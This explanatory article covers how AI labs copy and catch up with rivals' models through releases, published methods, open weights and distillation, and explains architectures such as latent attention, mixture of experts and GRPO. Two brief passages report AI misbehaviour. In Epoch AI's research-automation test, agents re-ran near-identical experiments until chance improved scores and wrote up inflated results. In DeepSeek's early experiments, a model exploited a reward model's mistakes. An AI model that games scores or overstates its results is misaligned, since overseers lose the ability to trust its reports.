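# How AI labs copy and catch up with each other's models: releases, published methods, distillation and lead times

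## How one lab's release becomes another lab's starting point

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a great deal from one another. When one releases a model that can do something new, others usually offer something comparable within months, often at a lower price. They read the first company's papers, if it publishes any, and experiment until they can reproduce the result. They also download models that other companies give away, and some train their own models on the answers a rival's model gives.

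In the AI industry, a lab is a company that develops models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability publicly available at the time. For any given capability, the leader is the lab that reaches it first and followers are those that reach it later, so a lab can lead in coding and follow in mathematics. The best-documented case is Chinese labs catching up with American ones, but US labs also study Chinese models, and all of them borrow from university research.

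### What goes into a model

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are used to predict what comes next in a text. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese startup DeepSeek described how it produced the weights of two models. The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is a convenient example.

The builders first choose an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that will use the model's parameters. DeepSeek, like nearly everyone, starts from the Transformer, a 2017 design that handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and combines information from earlier tokens to predict the next. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 61 layers and uses a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 384 small subnetworks, or experts, plus one that always runs, and a routing step picks six of the 384 for each token. Only 49 billion of the model's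 1.6 trillion parameters are used for a given token, which keeps running costs down.

Labs pay researchers to design a new method, then pay for compute (chips and time on them) to find out whether it works. The testing takes compute because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. These tests are so expensive that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), also spend more on experiments than on their final training runs.

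Next comes pre-training, a single long run in which the model processes text in batches. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Formally, this lowers the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it). V4-Pro processed 33 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so this run took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ operations. A run of this size requires a great many chips working in step, a large and well-filtered body of text, and engineers who can rescue the run when it goes wrong. During DeepSeek's run, the prediction error repeatedly jumped without warning, and returning to an earlier point did not prevent further jumps.

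A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but makes a poor assistant until it goes through post-training. Usually the lab first trains the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek trained separate specialists this way for mathematics, coding, following instructions and agent work (long tasks with software tools), and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The scarce inputs are tasks with trustworthy scores, software environments for attempting them, and patience. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of openly released models, reports that applying its mathematics recipe to a model late in training made the variety of the model's outputs collapse, and that alternating mathematics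 with coding avoided this. A rival who reads this can skip the failed experiment. Economists call this a spillover, meaning knowledge that reaches other firms without their paying to discover it.

The last stage is serving, which means running the finished model for customers. Its cost grows with the number of users and the length of their texts, so labs redesign their models to make it cheaper. On texts of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and a tenth of the working memory that DeepSeek's previous model needed. A shortage of chips can also limit how many customers a lab with a good model can serve. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

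### What a release gives away

A lab can put its work before the public in several forms, and how much a competitor learns depends heavily on which.

| Form of release | What outsiders can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Product (an app or website) | That the capability exists, how well it works, what users pay | Design, training data, weights, methods |
| API (the paid interface through which outside programs send requests) | The same, plus answers in bulk, for testing or for training | The same; the owner may also withhold the model's reasoning |
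| Weights | The finished parameters and the architecture; outsiders can run, alter and retrain the model | Training data, most of the training process, the experiments that failed |
| Technical report | Whatever methods, settings and results the lab chooses to describe | Whatever it leaves out |

People can use a closed model only through its owner's service, while anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Many people call open-weight models "open source", and People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. A fully open-source release would usually include the training data, the complete code and the training process, as Yicai Global's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* explains. Few labs release all of these.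 *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compared four leading Chinese model families, all of which came with weights, architecture and code, and with a technical report between two days and two and a half weeks after launch.

Labs that publish weights tend to sell access first. Moonshot launched K3 as an app and an API, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) promised the weights by 27 July. The company released them that day, along with the technical report and key training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The software analyst firm RedMonk puts the usual Chinese delay at 10 to 14 days in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026). US labs have often taken a hundred days or more, when they released weights at all. RedMonk thinks safety reviews explained most of the early delays and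 commercial motives explain the recent ones. That seems right, since only the developer can sell access to the model until the weights are out.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that releasing a model's weights lets a lab with few chips use other companies' chips. Those companies host the model on their own machines, which gives the developer more influence than it could gain by serving the model alone.

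### The cycle

The usual pattern has four stages. The spread of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, shows all of them.

Catching up begins when a leading lab releases something new. OpenAI launched the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 and disclosed little about how it trained the model.

Other labs then reproduce the result. Epoch AI notes that several labs had reasoning models within months of o1, some trained with several times less compute. DeepSeek released its model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

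In the third stage, followers add their own changes and publish them. DeepSeek had developed a reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, and an efficient variety of mixture of experts, and it released R1's weights under a very permissive licence. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax quickly turned to open releases in the following months, according to *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* by Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models. Followers also used DeepSeek's designs. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, calls Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 a DeepSeek-like model at trillion-parameter scale. Moonshot then changed the design again, and the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes a roughly 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2 to new components and better training recipes.

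Finally, cheaper models spread, some of them trained partly on the leader's outputs, and the leader releases newer models. K3's API cost a third as much as Claude Fable 5's, according to Xinhua. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers; RedMonk calls the American accusations unsubstantiated. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored DeepSeek's V3 at 94.1 on a composite of tests in December 2024, just short of the 95.5 it gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already released o1 by then.

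The current round looks much the same so far. Amazon (2026) released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December and tested it on software tasks from its own businesses. Ergo scored 65.4, above the previous generation of closed models (55.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 40.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8) and well below the current one (80.8 for GPT-6 Astra, 85.3 for Opus 5.5). Amazon wrote and ran the test, so the exact margins warrant some caution. Still, Ergo falls between the two generations, as one would expect of a follower in this cycle.

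In practice the stages overlap. Alibaba previewed its own next model within days of Moonshot publishing K3's weights, and the US leaders were already training successors. Leading labs also learn from the labs behind them. Epoch AI points out that a lab with plenty of compute can copy one with little, most easily when the smaller lab publishes its weights. Researchers also change employers in both directions. DeepSeek steadied its V4 training runs partly with a technique that it credits to OpenAI, while Amazon used Chinese models as a benchmark for its own model, Ergo. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that Amazon compared how well Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro predict code that Ergo had not seen in training, and found Ergo slightly ahead (an error of 0.1559 against 0.1564). An outsider can generally make that comparison only with a model whose weights are public. Ergo also has 256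 routed experts and one shared expert per layer, the same as DeepSeek's smaller V4 model. The match alone doesn't prove copying, since any engineer might choose 256. But Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Amazon built Ergo in about six months, and a team working that quickly has good reason to start from designs that others have shown to work.

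### What people mean by copying

Public argument about all this suffers from using one word for four different activities.

A lab rebuilds a method when it works out how a rival got a result and then does the work itself, with its own data and chips. DeepSeek's R1 rebuilt what o1 could do. The follower skips some of the research but still pays for the training.

Reusing published weights saves most of the training as well. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme has since chosen Alibaba's Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model. Developers who publish weights allow this reuse under licences whose terms vary considerably. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, for instance, required attribution from any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

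Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Labs routinely distil their own models. Google distils its small Gemma models from Gemini, and Anthropic distils Haiku from Opus. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. RedMonk explains that companies generally object to this as a breach of their terms of service, since courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights. Distillation can also be combined with reuse of another lab's weights, as when DeepSeek trained open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's output to make a set of small reasoning models.

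Stealing weights means taking a closed model's parameter files by breaking into a server or recruiting an insider. The thief gets an exact copy of the leader's model without needing a release, a paper or an API. Unlike the other three activities, theft doesn't depend on what labs choose to sell or publish, so it falls outside the cycle, and defending against it is a matter of security.

### Who releases what

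OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of smaller families, gpt-oss and Gemma. Anthropic publishes none, and says its main worry about open weights is the lack of safeguards.

Other US companies have moved towards openness in 2026, though not always steadily. Meta had published Llama's weights since 2023 but kept its successor, Muse Spark, closed in the spring. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced downloadable weights for an 816-billion-parameter version, with limits on commercial use. The startup Thinking Machines made its debut in July with the open-weight Inkling. The chip maker NVIDIA gives away its Nemotron models, which help it sell chips. Amazon also released an open-weight model, Ergo.

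Most of the largest open-weight models come from China. The main developers there are DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM), and MiniMax, Tencent and Baidu are also active. Not all of their releases are fully open. According to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service from 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, but very large operators must negotiate a separate agreement. The same week, Tencent announced Hy4 and promised to release its weights later, and Baidu opened only the base version of ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which has not been post-trained. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a restrictive one. Europe's main open-weight developer is the French company Mistral.

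Labs have switched between open and closed releases so many times that it makes more sense to apply those labels to individual releases than to labs. Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking in September, 51 percent were open in some way.

DeepSeek estimated that V4's reasoning was about three to six months behind the frontier, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026, though such figures depend on what counts as catching up. It is harder to tell why the lag is only a few months. Followers could be depending on the leaders' papers and outputs, doing capable research of their own, or simply getting more chips at about the same rate as everyone else. Cutting off access to a leader's model would matter a great deal in the first case and rather little in the other two.

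## What rivals learn from the fact of a release

Even if a lab publishes no paper, releases no weights and blocks its rivals' accounts, rivals still learn from the product announcement that the result is possible. That knowledge alone can save them a good deal of money. A lab that tries a new line of research may spend months of compute on an idea that could never have worked. Once somebody has a working result, that risk is gone, and any details released with it help others decide where to look.

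Suppose a lab has ten candidate methods that cost the same to test, and only one works. If it tests them in random order, it will need 5.5 tests on average to find the right one. If a rival's release rules out eight of the ten, the average falls to 1.5, a saving of nearly three quarters.

That calculation overstates the lab's position before the release, when it could not be sure that any of the ten candidates worked. If it thought there was a 50% chance that one did, it would expect to run 7.75 tests (5.5 if one works, all ten if none does). Suppose success is worth as much to the lab as 12 tests cost. The expected return is then worth 6 tests, less than the 7.75 the lab expects to run, so a sensible manager would turn the project down. After the release, the lab knows that one candidate works, so it can expect a return worth 12 tests for the cost of 5.5, even if the release rules out none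 of the ten.

The example leaves out the final training run, which the follower still has to pay for. A rich lab might also test all ten methods at once, so narrowing the list would save chips but not much time. Epoch AI calls the rush of effort that can follow a breakthrough a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that other runners soon broke once Roger Bannister had broken it.

### From o1 to R1

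OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), described the broad method as large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's written working, or chain of thought. Charts in the announcement showed accuracy rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. The post also included o1-preview's full reasoning on several problems, so readers could study how the model corrected itself.

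This gave rivals a lot to go on in deciding whether to spend money on reasoning, but much less for building the model. OpenAI did not disclose the training algorithm, the practice problems, how it scored attempts or the size of the model. It also hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, citing "competitive advantage" along with user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unedited thoughts. A competitor therefore couldn't just collect o1's reasoning in bulk and train on it. Programmers who used the API paid for reasoning tokens they could not see, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found frustrating.

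DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview, and claimed it performed at the same level. Alibaba released a preview of its own reasoning model, QwQ, the same month, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits o1 with being the first to achieve significant gains from longer reasoning, but calls how to do this well an open question. Researchers had already published several approaches, none of which had matched o1. DeepSeek tried two of them and abandoned both.

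DeepSeek tried using a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and harder to judge whether a step was right. The model in training also tended to exploit the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branching partial solutions and had helped DeepMind's AlphaGo master Go. There are far more ways to continue a text than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

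DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It gave its V3 base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded the model for correct final answers and for laying out its work in the required format. This training raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, close to the 74.4 percent of the September version of o1. The resulting model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and wrote output that was hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, against 79.2 for o1's December version, but on a test of factual recall it scored well below o1, at 30.1 percent against 47.0. DeepSeek said it took o1's scores from official reports because the API was difficult to reach from mainland China.

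So the release of o1 shortened the list of candidate methods without reducing it to one. Some of the public discussion may even have been misleading. The page for Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team* describes o1 as a merger of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning. A listener could easily have concluded that tree search was the missing piece.

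It is hard to say how much sooner R1 arrived because of o1. DeepSeek's researchers had already published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics, and they had a strong base model. According to *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, their founder Liang Wenfeng had brought 10,000 Nvidia chips with him when he moved from finance into AI research. They might have built a similar model without o1, somewhat later.

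The compute estimates also don't settle whether a follower needs less compute. Epoch AI's figure for o1 is ten times its figure for R1, but the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. The difference is therefore mostly between the two base models. The comparison also leaves out the failed experiments that a follower hopes to avoid.

Release dates are a rough guide to when labs learned to do something. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning working within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic spent far longer turning the result into a product than reproducing it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its rivals were probably further behind than the dates suggest.

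### AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, is a cleaner example because its followers had to work without DeepMind's paper. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built something close to it, called RoseTTAFold. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 went directly from a set of related protein sequences to a structure, using attention (the Transformer's central mechanism) and a component that treats rotated copies of a shape consistently. They did not know the exact architecture, the error measures used in training, or the other training techniques, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

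By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a 100-point measure of structural accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute. The outline of DeepMind's method was evidently enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The remaining gap of about ten points was presumably due to DeepMind's unpublished details or its larger training run.

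Rivals had much more information about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, but some of them still took far longer to follow. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, reports that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate it and fallen short.

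Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was compute, followed by a shortage of engineers who had trained models of that size. Data and ideas mattered less, because data was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas were public. Waiting made such a model cheaper to build. Cottier estimated that all the compute for OPT-175B, including trial and error, cost about $6 million, against $49 million for GPT-3, although the GPT-3 figure could plausibly be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Newer chips, better public software and published know-how all contributed to the fall.

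DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the data and the engineers, but they seem to have lacked the conviction that bigger language models would be so useful and that the gains from size would be so predictable. The fact of a release matters most to labs in this position. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) gives a best guess that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. Excitement about GPT-3 took off only after people began posting what they had made with the API, some time after the GPT-3 paper came out.

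That estimate is a rare attempt to measure how much it helps to know that something works, and little evidence supports it. One researcher told Cottier that GPT-3 probably led other labs to move towards large language models about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said that the people behind Gopher had already begun scaling up and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Cottier could not separate the effect of the GPT-3 paper from the effects of publicity or inside knowledge.

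A lab can keep a new model secret for a while. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, and thinks both delays probably slowed other developers. But a company that wants to sell the model gives up sales while it waits.

### Job changes, conversation and leaks

Some rivals learn about a lab's findings before they are announced. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcasters Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli discussed how unpublished findings get out. Wang's first answer was "Honestly, just San Francisco parties." People who studied or worked together talk to one another. Employees also leave often, and California does not enforce agreements that bar them from joining a competitor. They may not take their old employer's intellectual property, but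 they keep what they have learned. Wang also recalled that George Hotz, a guest on the podcast, had revealed that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and some of the researchers who wrote Meta's Llama paper founded Mistral. Fanelli considered Mistral's model better than Llama for its size, but thought at the time that Anthropic had not matched GPT-4. Fanelli believed the result depended on what the founders had worked on before. A large training run needs people who understand algorithms and others who can keep thousands of chips running together, and few employees know the whole system well enough to rebuild it elsewhere.

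Staff also move to the leading labs. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and that the richest labs often poach from others. A follower that discovers something useful may lose the person who discovered it to a richer lab.

Nobody has measured how much any of this contributes. Interviews turn up secrets that leaked, and there is no list of the ones that were kept. Cottier excluded staff leaks and espionage from the GPT-3 study because they did not seem to have played a part, but suspected that people at different labs shared news informally. A journalist appears to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or an early version of it, 11 months before the company announced it.

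Economists have studied spillovers in other industries, but without separating gossip and job changes from other channels. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. A benefit of that size gives little reason to think that spillovers could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

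### Whether AI agents make rebuilding cheaper

AI agents might reduce what a follower still has to spend on experiments and experienced engineers. They are already fairly good at reproducing results from a complete paper. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed individual charts of results from 100 well-known papers and asked agents to produce the missing charts by running the experiments. An agent had 60 minutes and one seventh of an Nvidia H200 chip for each task. If the original experiment was too big for those limits, the agent had to design a faithful smaller version.

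The researchers trained an agent, Faraday, on 242 of these tasks. Faraday is a version of Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B that directs a much larger model, GPT-5.5, to write the code. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73 percent of machine-learning tasks like those it had trained on, and on 60 percent of tasks from papers that apply AI to science, which it had not trained on. Its average advantage on the science tasks was 6 percent over Claude and 8 percent over GPT-5.5. These results call for some caution because the scorer was itself based on GPT-5.5, but human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the scorer had rated it higher.

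Recreating a chart in an hour suggests that some published research can be copied with little effort, but reproducing a frontier model is much harder. A paper also leaves out many of the choices behind a result, which is why Falck and colleagues consider replication good practice for research. If the leading lab keeps its methods secret, a lab trying to catch up doesn't even have a paper to work from.

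*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to that situation. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, cut off their internet access and asked for a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

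Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training so much that the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared runs of similar duration. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. A lab that used such agents would have to pay people to check all their work.

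Two newer models in Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra partially reconstructed the method and got the best score of any model, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, the researchers gave Fable 5 the paper. None of the three matched the original result. A follower with a competitor's full recipe would have a large advantage, but these agents could not make full use of it. The test covers only one invention, and another might have been easier to rebuild.

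A third experiment helps explain the difficulty. Researchers gave agents six days, a $3,000 budget and the central question from an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments by themselves. Both resulting papers were rejected, partly because the agents kept pursuing ideas that had stopped working. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* distinguishes open-ended research from tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents now make progress. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long research projects, likewise found them strong at engineering optimisation but limited in novelty.

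Agents that cannot recognise a dead end should help followers more than leaders, because followers already know which direction works. Fable 5 had trouble even when it had the SDPO paper, which suggests that this advantage is still modest, but it could grow quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35 percent of those that involved launching one.

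Agents on this scale are expensive, though. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and the heaviest users nearly ten times as much. A follower short of chips would struggle to match that, even with equally good agents.

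## Published architectures and training methods

A good technical report lets a rival lab start from the equations, rather than work out for itself how to get a result it knows only to be possible. DeepSeek has published several designs that other labs now use, and three have spread especially widely. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory needed to serve a model, DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic, and GRPO reduces the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning.

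### Latent attention

Serving a language model to many people at once takes a lot of memory, largely because of attention. In each layer of a Transformer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens. The better an earlier token matches, the more of its value goes into the result. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each of which normally has its own keys and values.

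The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with each token, and every conversation needs its own, so it limits how many users a chip can serve. The chip also has to read the cache each time it produces a token, and reading memory is slow compared with arithmetic.

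The model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has 128 heads per layer, with keys and values of 128 numbers each. An ordinary cache would hold 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache would take up about four megabytes per token, or 512 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens.

DeepSeek had introduced a way round this in its previous model, V2. A learned matrix compresses each token's internal representation from 7,168 numbers to 512, called the latent vector. The server caches this vector and 64 more numbers, shared by all 128 heads, that encode the token's position in the text. Other learned matrices can recover every head's keys and values from the latent vector. The cache therefore holds 576 numbers per token per layer, about 57 times fewer than 32,768, and the same long conversation needs nine gigabytes.

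The factor of 57 overstates the design's advantage, because other labs had already shrunk their caches. In Meta's Llama 3, each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can run language models, lists eight such sets per layer, which works out to 2,048 numbers per token. DeepSeek's cache is 3.6 times smaller than that. DeepSeek reported performance comparable to ordinary attention, although compressing the keys and values into 512 numbers could have made the model worse.

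### Mixture of experts

Google researchers were building language models with mixtures of experts by 2017. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, and added a shared expert that runs for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In most layers, a router picks eight of 256 experts for each token. The layer weights their outputs by the router's scores and adds them to the shared expert's output.

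Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many, though it would probably also have been better. The largest Llama 3 is a fairer comparison. It uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and so does about eleven times as much arithmetic per token as V3, but V3 beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests.

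The design does not save memory. Any token might need any expert, so the server must hold all 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. That suits an operator with many chips and enough customers to keep all the experts in use, but it is much less convenient for someone with a single machine.

Training a mixture of experts is also difficult because the work tends to become unbalanced. Experts that happen to receive more tokens early on improve faster, so the router sends them still more, while the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Labs usually discourage this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number, positive or negative, to the router's score for each expert, and uses it only to choose experts. After each training step, the program lowers the number for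 overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. DeepSeek kept this method in V4, with a slight imbalance penalty as a backup.

### GRPO

In reinforcement learning, it helps to measure whether an answer was better than expected as well as whether it was right, because a correct answer to an easy problem teaches the model little. PPO, the older standard method, estimates the expected score with a second network, called a critic, that is often as large as the model being trained.

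DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), eleven months before it released R1. GRPO replaces the critic with an average. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training program compares each answer's reward with those of the others, as *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

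If the model writes eight answers and only one is correct, with correct answers scoring 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer therefore gets an advantage of +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. The program limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

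A lab using PPO keeps the model, the reference copy and the critic in memory. With GRPO it needs only the first two, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. It also doesn't have to train the critic, but it has to generate far more answers per problem, because the average score of two or three attempts is a poor estimate of what the model can do.

The method has other weaknesses. In its simplest form, it gives every token in an answer the same credit, so a mistake in a solution that still reaches the right answer is rewarded along with the rest. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A lab therefore needs many problems that its model solves some of the time.

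Other labs and academics soon adopted GRPO. Alibaba used it to train Qwen3 in 2025, and *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* proposes changes meant to make training steadier and reasoning shorter. GRPO is the easiest of the three designs to borrow because a lab can apply it to a model it already has, whereas it usually has to wait for its next pre-training run to adopt a new architecture.

### From DeepSeek to Moonshot and back

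Seven months after DeepSeek released V3, Moonshot AI's next big training run produced Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion per token. Moonshot later trained K2 further to make Kimi K2.5, and the specifications in *Kimi K2.5* are very close to V3's. Both models have 61 layers, the same internal width and latent attention, and both use eight selected experts of the same size per token plus a shared one. Moonshot raised the number of routed experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads to 64, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. The two models share too many settings for coincidence to be a plausible explanation.

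Moonshot made more changes to the training method. An optimizer is the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights, and most labs used one called AdamW. In 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues published an alternative, Muon, which treats each matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Moonshot adapted Muon to large models, and for K2 it added QK-clip, which keeps attention scores from growing too large. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in the prediction error.

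About a year after Moonshot built on DeepSeek's architecture, DeepSeek adopted Moonshot's version of the Muon optimizer for V4, with some changes. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it followed Moonshot's paper in rescaling the updates, which let it reuse settings it had tuned for AdamW, but it changed the calculation that evens out the updates. It also left out QK-clip, because V4 limits attention scores by normalising queries and keys directly.

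| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | July 2025 | First half of 2026 | July 2026 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32 billion | 49 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Routed experts (used per token) | 256 (8) | 384 (8) | 384 (6) | 896 (16) |
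| Attention | Latent | Latent | Two kinds of compressed attention | Kimi Delta Attention, with latent attention in about a quarter of layers |
| Main optimizer | AdamW | Muon with QK-clip | Muon | Muon, applied to each head separately |

By then DeepSeek had moved on from latent attention. Latent attention shrinks each token's entry in the cache, while V4 reduces the number of entries by merging those of neighbouring tokens. V4 has two kinds of attention layer. One merges small groups of tokens, and a scoring component then picks which merged entries to use for each new token. The other merges much larger groups and uses all the merged entries. Both also keep the most recent tokens unmerged, since those tend to matter most. DeepSeek says that for a text of a million tokens, the cache is about 2 percent of the size that a common design with eight shared sets of keys and values would need.

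V4 also changes how layers pass information on. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that the next layer reads. Other researchers had proposed splitting this total into several parallel streams and mixing them between layers, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many such layers. It therefore required the mixing weights to be non-negative and each row and column of the weight matrix to add up to one, so that mixing can move a signal between streams without amplifying it.

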